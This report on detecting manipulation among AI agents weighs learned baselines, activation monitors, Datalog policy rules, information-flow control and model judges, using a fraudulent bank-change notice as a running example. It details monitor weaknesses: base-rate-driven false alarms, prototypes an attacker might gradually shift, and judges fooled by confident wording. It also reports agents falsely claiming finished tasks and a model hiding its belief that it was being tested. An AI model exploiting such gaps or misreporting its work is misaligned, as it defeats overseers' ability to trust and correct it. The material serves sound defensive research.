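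Attacks were often not unusual. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Together they made about eight million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scanning counts as an attack, then attacks were part of that network's ordinary traffic. A detector trained on that traffic would learn to ignore scans unless someone removed them from the training data first, which Gates and Taylor describe as a great deal of work.

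The same gap applies to the false bank notice from the supplier's agent. If the notice's score crossed the threshold, the accounts department would know that the wording was unusual, but someone would still have to find out who owns the account.

### Traffic that never settles down

Networks are also hard to describe statistically. Even basic characteristics such as bandwidth, the length of connections and the mix of applications vary enormously, and traffic comes in large bursts. Gates and Taylor cite Paxson's earlier finding that no site is typical. Yet most of the papers they reviewed had no plan for retraining the detector as traffic changed.

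Totals over many events are steadier than single events, and anomaly detection had its early success with such totals. Sommer and Paxson acknowledged that operators used commercial products that kept statistics on heavily aggregated traffic. These products helped in practice, but their purpose was much narrower than most researchers had in mind.

Hourly connection counts can reveal a flood of traffic but not a single malicious connection. Suppose a network normally receives 10,000 connections an hour. If they arrived independently, the hourly count would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, or 1% of the average. A flood of 5,000 extra connections would be 50 standard deviations above normal. Real traffic is burstier than this, so the margin is smaller, but a flood of that size should still be obvious. One malicious connection moves the count by only a hundredth of a standard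 deviation. Adding up events gives a steady baseline but discards the details that could reveal a single attack.

Researchers struggled to measure how well detectors worked because they had little real traffic to test them on. Network traffic contains private communications, so organizations seldom share it, and anonymizing it may remove the features that a detector measures. Many researchers instead used simulated traffic, especially from the DARPA evaluations of the late 1990s. Gates and Taylor report that one detector, LERAD, caught 64% of the attacks in the DARPA traffic but 40% in real traffic from a university, with ten false alarms a day in each. The 40% figure is rough because the university traffic contained only a few known attacks.

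They also cite an experiment by Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan, who built datasets of varying regularity and hid anomalies in them. Regularity strongly affected how well a detector performed. Maxion and Tan warned against moving a detector to an environment much more or less regular than the one where it was trained.

### How far operators use learned detectors now

Machine learning is now common in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers and networks. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), run by a security training institute, 53% of respondents said they used machine learning to detect threats, up from 51% a year earlier. The share who rated it "very useful" rose from 22% to 39%. But machine learning here includes classifiers trained on labeled attacks, so the figures don't show how many organizations rely on a learned baseline.

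The closest category in Lemon's survey is behavior-based analysis. After 2010, vendors increasingly sold tools that profile individual users and devices and raise an alarm when, for instance, an account suddenly downloads far more files than usual. Respondents rated the broader categories as follows:

| Type of tool | Extremely effective | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection (software on individual computers) | 43% | 46% |
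| Intrusion detection and prevention systems | 19% | 59% |
| Behavior-based analysis | 20% | 47% |
| AI and machine-learning tools | 16% | 36% |

Two-thirds of respondents therefore considered behavior-based tools at least effective, a much better record than Sommer and Paxson found for anomaly detection in 2010. These are practitioners' opinions, though, and nobody measured what the tools missed. The categories also overlap, since endpoint products often contain learned detectors.

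Other surveys also show wide but shallow use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found such tools at the bottom of its satisfaction ranking. Both surveys include generative AI, so they are weak evidence about baselines in particular.

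Interviews with 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022, reported by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, help explain the reservations. The practitioners valued machine learning for catching subtle patterns that rules miss, but they saw false alarms as its overwhelming drawback and generally wanted to use it alongside rules. They didn't always find rules easier to understand, however. A complicated rule written by a colleague who has since left can be as puzzling as an anomaly score, so signatures don't automatically close the semantic gap. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interview studies that found low adoption of machine learning and attributed it to unreliable alarms and to models that teams couldn't test adequately. The contrast with Lemon's 53% may be partly due to the studies'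 different dates, and it may also arise because a team that buys an endpoint product gets whatever machine learning is inside it, without having chosen a learned detector.

Researchers still describe a gap between their test results and practical use. *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026) cites an accuracy of 99.92% on one test dataset but calls the remaining gap to deployment critical. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists the recurring obstacles as poor public datasets, cost and privacy, and models that get worse when traffic changes, most of which would have been familiar in 2010. In a small laboratory test described in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), a signature engine did most of the useful detection in live sessions, while the learned part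 raised almost no alerts. The learned part was a classifier rather than a baseline, so the test illustrates how poorly learned detectors can transfer to live traffic more than the closed-world problem.

### What changes when the traffic is between agents

Gates and Taylor allowed that Denning's assumption may have been correct in 1987, when the main concern was intrusion into a single system, but objected that researchers had applied it to networks almost unchanged. Later tools that profile users and devices are closer to Denning's original setting, and so is an agent with its own credentials, a fixed job and a log of everything it does. An agent that negotiates with strangers over the open internet has more in common with the network traffic that early detectors handled badly.

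Agents also write in ordinary language, which helps the monitor. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, consider it increasingly impractical to inspect the contents of network traffic, because of encryption, privacy concerns and sheer volume. Network monitors can instead use flow records, which list which machines connected to each other, when, and how much data they exchanged. But a company can log its own agents' messages before encryption, so a reviewer who gets an alarm can read the message. That narrows the semantic gap considerably but doesn't close it, because a reviewer who reads the false bank notice still can't tell from the text whose account it is.

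Fixed roles are a second advantage. A company decides what its invoice agent is for, so it can define unacceptable behavior more easily than a network operator whose users run whatever software they like. A fixed role should also make behavior more regular, which Maxion and Tan's experiment suggests would strongly affect detection. But the more precisely a company can describe a role, the less it needs a learned baseline. If an agent only needs to contact three other agents, a one-line rule can block its messages to anyone else.

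Complete logs make it easier to obtain clean training data. A company can run its agents in a closed environment and record only harmless activity, as Solomon and colleagues did for LumiMAS. Nobody can do this with a live network connected to the internet. But the recorded traffic is simulated, and it may lack the unusual customers and unforeseen tasks of real operation. Live traffic is realistic but may contain attacks. The logs are complete only inside the company, because it cannot see inside a supplier's agent.

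Manipulation will probably stay rare among a company's own agents, but agents that anyone can contact may come to receive manipulative messages as constantly as networks receive scans. A baseline learned from live traffic would then include manipulation as part of normal traffic. But the company would also have plenty of examples of attacks, and could train a classifier on both normal and manipulative messages, as builders of spam filters do. Miao and colleagues learn from normal conversations mainly because labeled attacks are scarce, which would no longer be true of the most common kinds.

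Free wording and open-ended tasks make the monitor's job much harder. Network protocols have written specifications, yet many of LERAD's anomalies came from software that followed the rules in an unusual way. Ordinary language has no comparable specification. An agent can phrase a payment reminder in thousands of ways, and a general-purpose agent may get a new kind of task with every request. BlindGuard raised false alarms on honest agents that set out their calculations in an unusual format, which looks like the same problem. A text encoder smooths out some of this variation, but it may also lose the exact digits of an account number.

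The record of intrusion detection therefore seems a poor guide to fixed pipelines inside one company, where at least the metadata should be much more regular than internet traffic. It's a better guide to agents that plan freely or deal with outsiders. The semantic gap affects both, since even a very regular pipeline will sometimes do something new for a good reason.

### Starting from the attack

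Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to narrow the task to particular attacks in a particular environment rather than give up machine learning. They also advised them to understand what the detector measures and why an attack would change it. The Stanford notes illustrate this advice by contrasting two detectors. The first looks for network packets in which some byte values are unusually frequent, on the assumption that attacks have different byte frequencies from normal traffic. The notes question the basis for that assumption.

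The other detector examines the values that visitors send to programs on a web server. An attack that overflows a program's memory has to send a lot of data, so the value will be unusually long. An attack that tries to reach forbidden folders uses many dots and slashes. The builder can predict which attacks should raise an alarm and why, and which ones won't.

Gates and Taylor recommend much the same order of work: decide which malicious activities to look for, ask which of their characteristics might be anomalous, and build a detector for those. They also want software to sort anomalies by type, so that an administrator doesn't have to interpret each one from scratch. They suggest also using anomaly detection to recognize legitimate traffic and filter it out, leaving the rest for closer analysis.

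Judged by this advice, embedding distance resembles the byte-frequency detector, because nobody has given a strong reason why false statements should lie farther from the average message than true ones. BlindGuard's random noise isn't based on any particular attack either. The advice helps explain LumiMAS's mixed results with metadata. Its metadata detector did well against a web page that lures agents into following link after link, which increases running time and tool calls. It did badly against false information in a database, which need not change either.

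For the bank notice, the useful feature is an account number that the supplier has never used. A monitor for that feature would flag the thief's notice along with every honest change of bank. It should raise far fewer alarms than the general monitor's 10,000 a day, and the accounts department would know to telephone the supplier about each one. It would need only the supplier's payment record, not a learned baseline. Sommer and Paxson also anticipated this outcome when they suggested using machine learning to discover which features matter and then building an ordinary detector around them.

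## The case for rules, model judges and internal signals instead

A flag on new account numbers helps only if someone in the accounts department acts on it before the next payment goes out. The company could instead make its payment software refuse a new account number until an employee has phoned the supplier. The thief's notice would then do no harm, even if it looked ordinary and nobody questioned it.

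Some researchers doubt that learning what normal messages look like is the best protection against manipulation. Some of them want written rules about what agents may do. Others want a language model to read the messages for meaning, or want to inspect an agent's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

### A rule for the bank notice

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a tool called FORGE that enforces written rules while agents work. They assume that an agent may attempt anything, because of an attack or a simple misunderstanding. Whenever an agent is about to take a sensitive action, such as sending an email or changing a record, FORGE first checks the action against the rules and blocks it if it breaks one. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One for the bank notice could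 look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- ChangesAccount(a, supplier, account),
           not ConfirmedByPhone(supplier, account).
```

In words, block action *a* if it changes a supplier's account and nobody has confirmed that account with that supplier by telephone.

Suppose the invoice agent accepts the thief's notice and tries to update the supplier's record. The software finds no confirmation, so it refuses the change, regardless of the message's wording or anomaly score, and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then ask an employee to call the supplier. If the supplier has changed banks, the employee records the confirmation and the agent's second attempt succeeds. The rule also catches honest errors, such as an outdated number.

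This protection works only if the employee calls the number already on file, since a thief could put a false one in the notice. Agents must also be unable to write confirmations themselves, and every route to a payment must pass through the check. Palumbo and colleagues similarly assume that every sensitive action reaches FORGE before it takes effect, that the facts FORGE receives are accurate, and that the rules express what the user wants, since FORGE will permit a harmful action if the rules do.

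One test of FORGE applied approval rules to a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because agents had to ask for approval after a refusal and try again. Nobody was attacking the system, so the test shows that rules can hold across several agents but not whether they withstand manipulation.

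### Tracking where data came from

The telephone rule prevents one kind of harm. Information-flow control, which Denning set out in 1976, is more general. Software labels each piece of data, for example as untrusted or confidential, and copies the label to everything the data influences. It then blocks forbidden combinations. If an agent summarizes a stranger's email, the summary is also labeled untrusted, and so is a payment request that another agent writes after reading the summary. Defenses for agents increasingly take this approach, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

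Strict versions prevent agents from doing much of their legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some tool outputs contain hostile instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In all four setups below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, which is itself a simple defense.

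| Added defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict rules, from an earlier system called FIDES, forbid any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context. This would stop an invoice agent that reads suppliers' messages all day from making payments. The provenance rules apply to each action separately, based on whether the user requested it and whether its target, such as an account number, came from an acceptable source. The agent can therefore pay the account in the supplier's record even after reading a stranger's email.

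Provenance rules still kept the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. With the list of allowed tools, which a language model draws up from the user's request, the agent lost only about an eighth, and the list stopped most of the attacks. A company might reasonably prefer the list where a successful attack would do little damage. It would be a poor defense against the bank notice, though, because an invoice agent needs the payment tool to do its job.

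Rules that closely match the work can even help agents do it. In simulated customer service for an airline, Palumbo and colleagues turned the airline's policies into Datalog, and the agents' average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Agents could learn from the refusals what they had got wrong and correct it. In a retail version, the gain was only about one percentage point.

Some attacks in AgentDojo succeeded because FORGE was not set up to check the agent's final written answer. That gap matters more in a multi-agent system, where one agent's answer is often another's input. A company would have to check outgoing messages too, or write rules covering every harmful action the next agent could take.

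### Labels that spread

Losing useful work is harder to avoid when there are several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that receives sensitive data as permanently sensitive. If that agent passes context to a second agent, the second becomes sensitive too, and so does a coordinator that only forwards the data. Security researchers call this label creep.

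Gregory and colleagues simulated it without using language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and counted how many calls introduced sensitive data or ran on an agent already labeled sensitive. A strict policy might block any of these calls. They compared each network with an ideal one in which agents that need each other's results are linked directly. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal, and a ring raised it by about three.

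Adding direct links, using more agents, and giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents each reduced the problem. But links also need monitoring, and their number grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Labels still spread even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests loosening the restrictions on data with an authenticated origin, such as signed technical documentation. That seems reasonable for documentation but risky for the bank notice, which will carry a valid signature if the thief has taken over the supplier's agent.

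It is also hard to tell which data influenced a model's output, because a language model mixes everything in its context. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs these influences. On 400 scenarios created for the purpose, it traced data from source to action with an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint analyzes a run after it has ended, so it could help explain a fraudulent payment but not prevent it.

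Rules have a more basic limit when manipulation leads to an allowed action. Suppose a supplier's agent falsely claims that a part is scarce, and a company's buying agent agrees to pay 8% more. The buying agent is authorized to negotiate prices and is supposed to consider the supplier's messages. The company could cap price increases, but below the cap a rule can't distinguish a false claim of scarcity from a true one.

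### Model judges

A model judge might do better here because, unlike an embedding distance, it could detect that the same supplier advertised plenty of stock the day before and explain the contradiction to whoever reviews the alarm.

General-purpose models can be unreliable judges, however. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that followed multi-agent runs and decided after each step whether to continue or raise an alarm. The judges were looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general-purpose models, raised a false alarm in 43.2% of safe runs. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task did so in 2.4%. The smaller model also identified the exact step of the mistake in 59.5% of failed runs, against 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its advantage was mostly in avoiding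 false alarms.

Judging every step gives a model many chances to be wrong. If a run had ten steps and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 43.2% per run would correspond to about 5.5% per step. The trained model's rate would be about 0.24% per step.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of excerpts. One excerpt in each pair ended just before a mistake, where the model should continue, and the other included the mistake, where it should raise an alarm. They then rewarded the model for naming the correct step and the agent responsible. This training required labeled failures, which a learned baseline is supposed to make unnecessary. Some of these failures contained mistakes that Zhang and colleagues had inserted, and for the others, several language models voted on where the mistake was.

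The 2.4% figure also comes from runs in the same collection as the training data. A second test used runs from elsewhere, but all of them had failed, so it couldn't measure false alarms on safe runs. The trained model's lead was much smaller on open-ended tasks than on mathematics or coding. The mistakes were things like faulty deductions and malformed tool calls, and no agent was trying to persuade the judge that nothing was wrong.

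One example does resemble the bank notice. A search agent answered a question with Horwich when the correct town was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the whole run, classified it as safe. The trained model attributed the mistake to the search agent, but to a later step than the one where it occurred.

### When agents claim to have finished

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false successes, a common kind of false statement in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an agent might tell an airline customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani compared model judges with a lightweight text detector based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. When each method flagged 10% of the customer-service runs, the detector found 72% of the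 false successes and the best judge found 13%.

Those two figures exaggerate the difference. Half of the detector's alarms were right, compared with 58% of the judge's, which is odd if the judge found so much less. The explanation lies in the base rates, which follow from the other measures:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

This gives a false-success rate of about 7% (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) for the detector's test set and about 45% (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13) for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can find only 22% of them. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The detector was still clearly better, with an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. No judge exceeded 0.65, which isn't much better than guessing.

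Advani attributes this to judges mistaking confidence for evidence. The judges rated runs containing words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Giving them the full task specification didn't solve the problem. If judges make the same mistake when checking for manipulation, they may be especially likely to accept a false bank notice written in the confident tone of a real one. But Advani's judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

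The light detector trained on labeled examples of false success, so it doesn't support the case for learned baselines either. It also depended on the vocabulary of a particular business. When it was trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, its AUC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new business brought the AUC back to around 0.8.

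False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tests and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check what the agent had done. The telecom tests included only 15 cases and differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the pattern supports checking a claim against an independent record, as the telephone rule does, rather than judging how the claim reads.

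### Looking inside the model

A company that runs its own models can examine their activations as well as their messages. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers increasingly write text that looks harmless, but that an attack may still change an agent's activations. Their monitor, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response. It then works almost exactly like the simple monitor for content, with activations in place of text embeddings. It scales each activation vector to length 1, averages the vectors from harmless responses to get a prototype, and raises an alarm when a new response's cosine distance from the prototype exceeds 0.12. AcMAS is still an anomaly detector with a learned baseline, so if it works well, that is evidence against relying on the text of messages, but not against baselines in general.

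Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with monitors that represent the agents as a graph, including G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. In synchronized systems, where all agents respond in rounds, AcMAS had an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the graph-based approach. In unsynchronized systems, where each agent starts work when its task is ready, the figures were 0.93 and 0.38. The 0.38 appears to be an average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard alone averaged about 0.43 in the detailed results, so AcMAS's lead over it is somewhat smaller but still very large. The graph monitors are designed for agents that work in rounds, which puts them at a disadvantage in the unsynchronized tests, while AcMAS doesn't need rounds because it scores each agent separately. Its false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7%.

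Some of the attacks were quite subtle. In one, the question was whether hertz measure pitch, and the attacker added plausible passages suggesting that pitch depends on much more than frequency. AcMAS detected about 95% of the agents compromised by attacks of this type, a much more encouraging result for detecting ordinary-looking falsehoods than BlindGuard's. But this result may not extend to the bank notice. The company's invoice agent would read a well-formed account number, and it isn't obvious why a thief's number should affect the agent's activations differently from a genuine one.

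AcMAS also has some of the usual weaknesses of relying on a baseline. Xu and colleagues used attack examples to help choose its threshold. At a threshold of 0.08, the false-alarm rate rose to 12%, and at 0.16 the monitor missed 15% of compromised agents. Performance dropped when the agents moved to a new subject, although 50 to 100 harmless runs were enough to rebuild the prototype. In synchronized systems, AcMAS keeps updating the prototype with responses it classifies as normal, so an attacker might be able to shift it gradually. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved this problem.

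The monitor needs access to the model's internals. A company can read the activations of an open-weight model on its own computers, but usually not those of a model it rents over the internet. It can't read those of a supplier's agent, where any sign of an intention to deceive would be.

### How developers use internal signals

Companies that develop frontier models have this access and a growing reason to use it. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that monitors may catch less by reading what models write, because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Its interpretability team is therefore focusing more on monitoring activations.

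One method translates a model's activations into text that people can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a set of activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A description may indicate what is unusual about a set of activations, which their distance from a prototype can't show. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations.

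Lindsey says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy ways of monitoring activations, so Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the methods as finished. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

OpenAI's internal monitoring system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), combines several methods. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behavior, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI can do this because it controls the models and keeps the logs.

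## How often an alarm would be right

Every monitor described so far raises some false alarms. Bayes' theorem shows exactly how its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on the base rate. With a base rate $b$, a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

The numerator is the share of all messages that are manipulative and raise an alarm. The denominator is the share of all messages that raise an alarm for any reason.

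People tend to forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy ones.

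### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson applied the theorem to a small computer site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers write a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
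|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

A simple count gives the same results. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The officer gets one false alarm a day if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, and 100 if it is 1 in 1,000. At either rate, the officer gets at most two true alarms a day.

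The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. The reason is clearer in the odds form of the theorem:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{D}{F}$$

The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio, $D/F$. The detection rate $D$ cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. But the false-alarm rate $F$ can keep falling toward zero, and reducing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the odds by 100.

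*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's longer version from 2000, compares this requirement with published test results. Two statistical anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, but a detector that had learned which system calls privileged Unix programs normally make came close to meeting the requirement. Hofmeyr and colleagues studied the same kind of program, whose behavior is very regular, so this result fits the argument that regular behavior is easier to monitor.

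Axelsson called the assumed probabilities subjective and asked researchers to measure them. The assumed ten records per intrusion may also be too few for some cases that anomaly detectors are meant to catch. Axelsson acknowledged that a thief using a stolen account could leave traces in many more records.

### The company's alarms

At the company with a million messages a day, 20 are manipulative, which is the same base rate as at Axelsson's site. Suppose its monitor detects 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless messages. It would raise 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.18%. Employees would investigate more than 550 alarms, on average, to find one that was right.

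| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18 | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate must be near 0.0018%, or one false alarm in about 56,000 harmless messages. Even the trained judge in *AgentForesight* had a rate of roughly 0.24% per step, more than 100 times too high.

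A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. If the manipulative messages read like routine business, the likelihood ratio is 1 and precision equals the base rate of 0.002%, so an alarm about the false bank notice would give the company no information.

A lack of alarms isn't very informative either. Even if the monitor detects 90% of manipulative messages, about two in a million unflagged messages are manipulative, compared with 20 in a million of all messages. That is a real improvement, but an unflagged message is probably harmless mainly because nearly all messages are harmless.

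The same detector can have very different precision on different datasets. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that one detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18% on datasets with base rates of 100%, 82% and 10.5%, respectively. Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7% for the third dataset, whereas averaging the first two results would have given a prediction of about 95%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, made the same calculation for detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One simple detector had a respectable AUC of 0.88, but if 2% of runs were attacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. If 0.1% of runs were attacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

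Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of a set of deliberately difficult ones. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones. A company with many odd but legitimate messages could get much lower precision than another with the same monitor and the same rate of manipulation.

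### Messages and conversations

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. Suppose the company's agents hold conversations of 50 messages each, and a conversation counts as flagged when any of its messages raises an alarm. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

A vendor could therefore truthfully give this monitor's false-alarm rate as 1% or as 39%.

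Counting conversations instead of messages hardly changes precision, because the alarms are the same. The company has 20,000 conversations a day. If the 20 manipulative messages are all in different conversations, the base rate per conversation is 0.1%, 50 times the rate per message. But the monitor flags about 7,900 harmless conversations and 19 manipulative ones, so its precision is 0.24%.

To flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.02% of harmless messages. If it still caught 90% of the manipulative conversations at that stricter threshold, the company would have about 200 false alarms a day and a precision of 8%. This is a large improvement, but it requires a much better monitor.

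Scoring a detector on longer units, such as whole conversations, can also make it look better than it is. If a conversation contains one manipulative message, an alarm about a harmless greeting in the same conversation counts as a detection. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests on coding agents. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent departed from its authorized task in a harmful or risky way. Over three-quarters of the alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. The patterns also flagged 78% of clean runs.

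### Combining alarms

The best reply to Axelsson's argument is that a company doesn't have to act on a single alarm. Suppose a sender has a 0.002% chance of being manipulative, and several independent monitors each flag 90% of manipulative senders and 1% of honest ones. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the sender is manipulative by 0.90/0.01 = 90.

| Alarms about the sender | Odds of manipulation | Probability |
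|---|---|---|
| 0, before any monitoring | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 94% |

Three monitors that are nearly useless alone could thus give a reliable warning together. If the company waited for all three alarms, it would catch only 0.9³, or 73%, of manipulative senders, rather than the 90% that each monitor flags.

The calculation also has to include monitors that raise no alarm. Each one multiplies the odds of manipulation by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. If two monitors flag a sender and a third doesn't, the probability of manipulation is 1.6% rather than 14%. Ignoring the number of messages causes a similar mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sender with 300 harmless messages will trigger about three alarms by chance, so three alarms are no reason to suspect it.

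A more serious difficulty is that real alarms are seldom independent. An honest sender who triggers one monitor is usually more likely than other honest senders to trigger the next. For example, if a supplier installs new invoicing software, the wording, length and timing of its messages may all change on the same day. Suppose an honest sender who has triggered one monitor has a 50% chance of triggering each of the others. The second and third alarms then multiply the odds of manipulation by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each. After three alarms, the probability of manipulation is about 0.6% instead of 94%.

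Repeated alarms from one monitor can have a common cause too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations to detect planted instructions. Probes trained in the standard way flagged the attacks but also flagged a median of 80% of the clean counterparts, even in applications that the training had covered. If such a probe responds to the subject or format of a conversation, it may keep raising alarms for as long as the conversation lasts, and ten of those alarms would be little better evidence of an attack than one.

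Some ways of combining monitors lower precision. If the company investigates every alarm from any of three independent monitors, it gets about 30,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, found that a combined detector had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the combined detector's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

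Combining evidence works better when it comes from different sources. Suppose a notice that a supplier has changed banks gets a high anomaly score, and the supplier says by phone that it hasn't changed banks. New invoicing software could explain the score but not the supplier's answer. The phone call is also much stronger evidence than another score calculated from the same message.

### Precision of model judges

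StepShield also tested a model judge, which looked much better than the text patterns. The judge ran on GPT-4.1 mini and checked each of a coding agent's actions before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of its alarms would be right if 8.1% of runs were rogue.

The 60% is a projection that Felicia and colleagues calculated with Bayes' theorem. They combined the judge's results on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, all generated by language models, with a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in a larger collection they put together. They consider this rate conservative because agents failed more often in other safety tests, but those tests used scenarios designed to expose failures, so the results are not evidence of how often agents go rogue at work.

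The judge would do much worse if rogue runs were rarer:

| Share of runs that are rogue | Precision of the judge |
|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.002% | 0.03% |

The judge's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the 5.6% estimate is based on it having flagged six of 108 clean runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%. At a base rate of 8.1%, precision would be 76% at the low end of that interval and 42% at the high end.

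Newer models have done better in some tests. Abbasi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to run AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that checks whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On one collection of runs, it flagged 88% of the hijacked ones and 3.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 32% of its alarms would be right if 2% of runs were hijacked, and 2.3% would be right if 0.1% were. On another collection, only 5.4% of its alarms would be right if 2% of runs were hijacked, so a good result on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

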